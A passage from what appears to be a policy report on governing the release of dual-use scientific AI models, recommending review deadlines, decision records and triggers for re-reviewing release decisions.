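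Reviews also need a deadline. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that committees controlling access to scientific data can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions. A 30-day limit and a written explanation for each decision would help with both problems.

### What to record, and when to look again

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to decide again at each major stage whether to proceed or stop, and to record the options they considered and their reasons. The laboratory's record should give the three estimates, their ranges and the names of the people who made them. It should also describe the harm considered, who would bear it, any benefits left unpriced, and the views of reviewers who disagreed.

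The most useful entry in the record is the result that would have changed the decision. For the third model, the laboratory could write that it will reconsider open release if experts conclude that the added probability is below 0.02%. It could also write that it lacks a reliable count of the groups likely to attempt a poisoning. A later reviewer would then know what to look for. The laboratory can publish most of the record but should leave out details that would help a poisoner.

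The record should also name someone to handle reports of misuse, because accountability for modified open models is still unclear, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

The laboratory should review a decision once a year, and sooner if one of these things happens:

- it retrains the model on new data, changes its design, or connects it to a language model or laboratory robots
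- it wants to change the form of release, for example because a partner asks for the weights
- someone gets past a safeguard, or a user reports a dangerous result that the assessment didn't consider
- another developer publishes an equivalent model
- suppliers or remote laboratories start checking orders more strictly, or stop doing so

The first of these signs is based on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A review of a private model may well lead to a wider release. If the weights are already public, the laboratory can still withhold the next version and warn the OPCW, suppliers and remote laboratories about what it found.
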